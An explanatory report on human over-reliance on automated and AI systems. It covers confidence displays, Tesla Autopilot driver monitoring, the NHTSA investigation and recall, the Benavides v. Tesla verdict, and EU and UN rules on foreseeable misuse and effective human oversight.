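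Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and found support for explanations designed to help users check the output, for having the AI critique its own output, and for first-person expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure". The effect of such expressions depends on their wording. Numerical confidence scores can also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which these scores brought users' trust closer to a model's accuracy. However, Ibrahim and colleagues caution that reliable confidence scores are still difficult to compute for language models.

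A confidence display can lead people to stop checking outputs that carry no warning. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and users catch half of them, so 25 get through. With the display, users catch 90% of the errors it flags but only 10% of the others. If it flags 35 of the 50 errors, 3.5 flagged and 13.5 unflagged errors get through, for a total of 17. If it flags only 15, the total is 1.5 + 31.5 = 33, more than with no display. In this example, the display helps only if it flags more than half the errors, so an assessor should plant errors in outputs that carry no warning and measure how often users miss them.

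### Monitoring drivers' attention

Cars with partial automation issue reminders when the driver seems inattentive, and escalate them if the driver doesn't respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied 14 people new to such systems as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that from the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

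Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the reminders escalated, so a carmaker that counted only escalations would have seen a large improvement. But around the reminders, drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. About half of the 3,858 warnings came while drivers had at least one hand on the wheel, so the sensor also bothered drivers who were complying.

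*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports a more favourable result for another system. Over 14 months and 354,768 miles, drivers responded quickly to alerts and showed no sign of becoming used to them. This is much stronger evidence about how people respond to alerts, but the Tesla drivers responded quickly too. To find out whether monitoring makes drivers attentive, a carmaker has to measure where they look between alerts. Similarly, a software firm that makes reviewers tick "I have read this change" can't tell from the ticks whether they read it.

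### Scheduling practice without the system

Airline pilots already get some scheduled practice. US rules require them to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But counting landings doesn't test the mental work of manual flight, which gave the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study the most trouble.

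Nobody knows how often people must work without an AI system to keep a skill. After the Polish centres introduced their colonoscopy aid, doctors still did 47% of procedures without it. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, that much unassisted work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors who miss a growth during ordinary work may never find out. Practising on recorded cases with known findings would give them that feedback without putting patients at risk.

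A hospital can estimate how many more growths clinicians will miss if they practise without the aid on real patients. Suppose a clinician finds 90% of growths with the aid and 80% without it. Doing every tenth procedure unaided lowers the average to 89%. If the aid alone finds 75%, the clinician must catch 60% of the growths it misses for the two to reach 90% together. Without practice, the average would drop below 89% if the clinician came to catch less than 56% of those growths. So the practice increases the number of growths found only if it preserves skill, but preventing even a small loss is enough.

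Staff may save difficult cases for days when they have the system, or secretly use another AI, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did, so the hospital should assign cases at random and score the practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* also suggests training clinicians on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, which is similar to a reliance drill.

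### Removing the human check

In 2013, Google tested a system that drove on motorways and alerted the driver to take over when necessary. The test drivers were employees told to stay attentive, but Business Insider reports that one fell asleep at about 55 mph. Google dropped the feature. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports that John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, later said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

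Waymo later built cars that need no driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence that removing the driver can be safer than unassisted human driving, but the study doesn't directly compare driverless cars with the same cars under supervision. Fifty million miles is also too few to tell us much about deaths, since human drivers in the United States have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

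Before removing a human check, an organisation should compare how well the person and the system perform together with how well each performs alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses a study in which clinicians with AI support judged melanoma cases about 8 points better than clinicians alone, but about 2 points worse than the AI alone. The 2-point gap was narrowly within the range that chance could explain. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%, so removing the people would have left almost every task failing.

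A nominal check, in which someone approves the output but rarely catches an error, can be worse than none for two reasons.

**The reviewer introduces errors.** If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its right answers, the check improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With *e* = 5% and *c* = 10%, the check does more harm than good once the reviewer turns more than about 0.5% of the right answers into wrong ones. If some errors are much more serious than others, the assessor should weight them by severity.

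**Other people rely on the check.** Suppose a company would release a system without reviewers only if its error rate were at most 1%. It releases one with a 5% error rate because it expects reviewers to catch 80% of the errors. If they catch only 10%, the error rate after review is 4.5%, more than four times what the company would have accepted without reviewers.

In the second case, removing the reviewers would make things slightly worse, because the system would still have a 5% error rate. The company has to replace the protection the reviewers were supposed to provide. It needs evidence that the system is safe enough on its own in each place where people will use it, because safety can vary by location. Waymo's crash rate, for example, was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. The system also needs limits on what it may do, a safe way to stop, and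 automatic checks whose errors don't closely overlap with its own.

Someone must also watch the results and have the authority to withdraw the system. IIHS found that US crash data are too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion, partly because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Within an organisation, people who no longer check every output could thoroughly examine a random sample. This would also keep some of them in practice, because an organisation can't easily restore a human check once nobody has the skill to do it.

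### Will users and companies accept the extra effort?

People delegate because it is convenient. Communications of the ACM describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in a wide range of tasks. Paying them to be accurate helps only partly. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. Rewards for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but much of their reluctance to admit ignorance remained.

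Companies also gain from convenience. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that disengagement directly reduces use of a product and may reduce revenue. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that Tesla made its monitoring less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. One owner called the result "significantly less annoying", and a Tesla vice-president called it "much needed". Fewer unnecessary warnings could make drivers take the rest more seriously, but less annoyance doesn't show that they are watching the road. Fortune (2025) describes Elon Musk's vision of owners typing at the wheel, although Tesla asks drivers in its Model Y manual not to use their phones with Autopilot on.

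Users accept some monitoring more readily than companies might fear. IIHS surveyed nearly 3,500 owners of Subarus with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Dealerfloor (2026) reports that 87% kept it on all or most of the time, and seven in ten wanted it in their next car. The owners who accept the system may not include those who need it most. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* notes that drivers who get many alerts are likely to benefit most, and recommends making the system more acceptable to them.

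Users' approval affects whether they leave a measure switched on, but it doesn't reliably show whether the measure works. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, although questioning assumptions reduced over-reliance more. In the meal experiment, people rated forcing designs as more complex than explanations, and those who most liked the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

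### A procedure for choosing

**1. Match the measure to the response.** The table gives a reasonable starting point for each response, along with the adaptation to look for.

| Response found | Try first | Possible new adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Answer first, with the answer hidden from the model; show sources | Careless first answers |
| Complacency | Attention monitoring or reliance drills | Responding to alerts without paying attention |
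| Risk compensation | Limits on speed or on the size of changes | Splitting one risky change into several small ones |
| Deskilling | Scored practice; hints for learners | Secret use of another AI |
| Emotional dependence | Suggested breaks, then time limits with support | Moving to another chatbot |
| Reviewers add almost nothing | A different role, or no human check | Nobody left who can take over |

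**2. Estimating the loss in assisted performance.** Suppose the coding firm's trial finds that the 100 developers with the agent miss 50% of planted faults. The firm considers having reviewers write down where a change could go wrong before they read the agent's description of it. This would add three minutes to each of 26,000 reviews, or 1,300 hours over 26 weeks. If 3% of changes contain a serious fault, 780 changes are faulty, and cutting the miss rate from 50% to 30% would stop 156 more of them. The firm can compare the extra work, about eight hours for each additional faulty change stopped, with the cost of letting one through.

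**3. The firm repeats the test that revealed the problem.** It plants new faults of the same types and difficulty, after waiting about eight weeks so that reviewers have time to find shortcuts. Because results within a team resemble each other, 200 planted faults (ten per team) give only about as much information as 138 independent ones. A miss rate of 30% would then have a 95% interval of about 22% to 38%, entirely below the firm's limit of 40%. The firm also checks whether reviewers have started to approve larger changes or do worse in unassisted sessions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends counting both how often people correct a wrong first decision and how often they abandon a right one.

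If reviewers still miss about half the faults, the firm should have the agent produce smaller changes that people can check, not add another reminder. Otherwise, it should stop counting the review as a safeguard and require the agent to meet the safety target without it.

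## What regulators and courts require when nothing has malfunctioned

Companies can adopt such countermeasures voluntarily, but they are sometimes legally responsible for how people respond to a system that works as designed. The best-documented example is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and requires the driver's constant supervision.

### The Autopilot investigation

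NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. The Drive describes 11 crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no attention warning before the final minute, and four gave none at all.

The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 with NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

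| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering assistance by accident, and the car left the roadway | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which investigators determined this time. Among 135 drivers whose response they could reconstruct, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention, so the monitoring could work as designed while the driver was not watching the road.

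NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems paused and resumed by themselves. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the car too much. It concluded that weak checks on drivers' attention, combined with a system they could use almost anywhere, had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do.

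NHTSA's evidence suggests that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the Autopilot crashes or made them less severe. The crash counts don't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA also had no reliable crash rate for Autopilot and did not compare the same drivers with and without it.

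### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. It acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks for drivers using the steering feature away from controlled-access highways and could eventually suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025.

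That figure measures how many cars have the new software, not how many drivers now watch the road. On the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It cited its own preliminary tests and 20 crashes in updated cars. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

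Twenty crashes in about four months, without a figure for miles driven, can't show whether the update helped. NHTSA would need to know how often drivers looked away before and after the update. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

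*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla said it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

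Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. Each time he switched on the steering feature, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual restricted the feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". McGee admitted he knew it was his job to watch the road. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

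In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse it or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

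### How a working system can be defective

Product-liability law in Florida recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, as when a brake leaves the factory with a cracked part. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, even when every unit matches it. An otherwise safe product can be defective if its warnings are inadequate. Before the trial, Judge Bloom threw out the manufacturing claim against Tesla but let the design and warning claims go to the jury, as Fortune (2025) reported.

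Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, and neither requires a malfunction. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe.

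The risk-utility test also affects which baseline a design is compared with. Tesla made a risk-compensation argument that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" while protecting many others. Even if Autopilot reduces crashes overall, its design could still be defective if a practical change, such as a longer lockout, would have prevented much of the remaining harm. Similarly, the hospital monitor was better than no monitor but fell short of the performance claimed in its safety argument.

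Bloom applied similar reasoning to the warnings. Tesla argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. She replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find that danger less obvious. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was causation. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, said that Autopilot makes drivers complacent, but conceded that no specific study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than drivers without such systems. She also agreed that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. A controlled comparison of drivers' behaviour with and without the system would have helped either side.

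McGee was also using Autopilot on a road the manual excluded, while looking for a phone. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 21448 also covers, but not strictly a hazard of intended use. The verdict therefore gives little guidance on cases where a user follows every instruction but slowly loses attention or skill. NHTSA can address such cases more easily because it can act on a pattern across a fleet without proving what caused any one crash.

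### The EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when people use it for its intended purpose, as well as those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that tested only for faults and abuse would not meet this duty. However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. For example, the provider of a colonoscopy aid could build in a practice mode but couldn't make a hospital leave time for practice.

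Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI in the trial Sánchez reviewed. An assessor should therefore treat a training certificate as weak evidence of effective oversight and measure how many errors the overseers catch.

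These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The new dates, as Leaseurope gives them, are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. A colonoscopy aid would most likely come under this date.

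Cars are largely exempt from Articles 9 and 14, because the Act leaves their safety to vehicle-approval law. Coding assistants and companion chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, so neither article would require anyone to run the coding firm's trial.

General-purpose models have separate rules, and providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists four systemic risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include over-reliance or loss of skill. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or shut down a model, not that users stop checking its work.

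Providers who follow the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. A provider could include widespread loss of skill among these, but only if the provider itself judged the effect serious enough.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its instructions, and any ability to keep learning after sale.

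The recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the directive, come close to describing the Autopilot case. They count misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. They also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker that writes "remain attentive at all times" in the manual would therefore still have to defend the design.

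Under the directive, people injured by someone else's inattention could also recover more from the maker than they could in Florida. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to $23.1 million. The directive doesn't let a court reduce the maker's liability on the ground that a third party, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. Someone in Angulo's position could claim the full amount from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

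A defect remains difficult to prove when nothing has malfunctioned. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Without one, the claimant would have to show that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule, that the maker withheld evidence, or that technical complexity made the case excessively hard to prove.

### UN Regulation 171

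UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It has been in force since September 2024 in the EU and other countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Carmakers must design these systems to keep the driver engaged and must take effective measures against foreseeable misuse. They may not describe a system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do. The car must check whether the driver is still engaged, warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds, and escalate the warnings if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. A driver who repeatedly fails to stay engaged must lose access to the system until the car is next started, so McGee's habit of shifting into Park and back should not restore it. Amendments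 have since widened what these systems may do, so an assessor should check which version applies to a given car.

These rules address inattention much more directly than a general duty to assess risk does. But in 50 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds before the crash. A driver who looked away just as it appeared could crash before the first warning. The regulation also has no test of whether drivers can still steer well after a year of using the system. Carmakers must monitor safety-critical events on the road and report them to the approval authority, but a gradual loss of skill may not cause such an event for years.

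### The case for leaving responsibility with the user

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that manufacturers are not insurers and can't make a product that nobody will misuse. They also argue that each extra safeguard has drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. If a company that adds one safety feature becomes liable for not adding three more, it may add none. The driver, by contrast, can prevent the crash simply by looking up. Even the plaintiffs' side conceded that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds.

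The counterargument is that Tesla was better placed than McGee to prevent the crash during the three months before it. Tesla had a record of 23 lockouts and could have made the next one last a week, as one of the plaintiffs' experts suggested. General Motors was already restricting Super Cruise to the roads it was designed for. Benavides and Angulo bore the risk without having agreed to supervise anything, and a rule based only on the driver's conduct would ignore them. Holding the company responsible also doesn't excuse the driver, since the jury assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee.

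The argument that the user is responsible is strong for a driver who could have left a phone on the floor, but weaker for one whose attention drifts on a long, uneventful road. A company that relies on such drivers should have to show that its design helps them stay alert. The concern about innovation is a stronger objection to the punitive damages, which were nearly five times the compensation and hard for any company to predict.

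### What the rules leave open

| Rules | A slow loss of skill | Who gathers the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's recall powers | Hard to detect until it causes crashes | The agency, usually after crashes |
| Product liability | No claim until somebody suffers damage | The injured person's experts and the maker's |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Covered as a foreseeable risk to health or safety | The provider, with no minimum length of study |
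| UN Regulation 171 | Not tested | The carmaker, mainly from safety-critical events |

**Slow effects.** The new directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. A clinician who finds fewer growths than before has suffered none of these. A patient whose tumour the clinician missed would have been injured, but if the aid was off that day, the patient would have to prove that a product not in use caused the injury. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years where an injury is slow to appear.

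A bystander can sue, as Angulo did, but evidence about drivers in general will rarely be enough to win. Suppose a system leads drivers to go faster, and this raises the number of people they injure from 100 to 115. For any one victim, the chance that the extra speed was responsible is 15/115, or 13%. Florida requires proof that a defect was "more likely than not" a substantial factor, so a victim relying only on statistics would have to show that the change in behaviour more than doubled the number of injuries. Benavides's family and Angulo did not have to rely on statistics alone because they had the individual driver's record of lockouts and his testimony that he expected the car to stop.

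None of these rules requires anyone to test people before they get a system, follow them for a year and test them again without it. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to collect data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, but not on how users perform without them. In the Autopilot case, a public agency did much of the work, spending more than two and a half years reconstructing crashes. Regulators could instead require makers to fund independent studies as a condition of sale, as medicines regulators already do for some drugs. Tesla could easily afford this, but the cost could keep a small company out of the market, so a fair rule might apply only once a product has a certain number of users.
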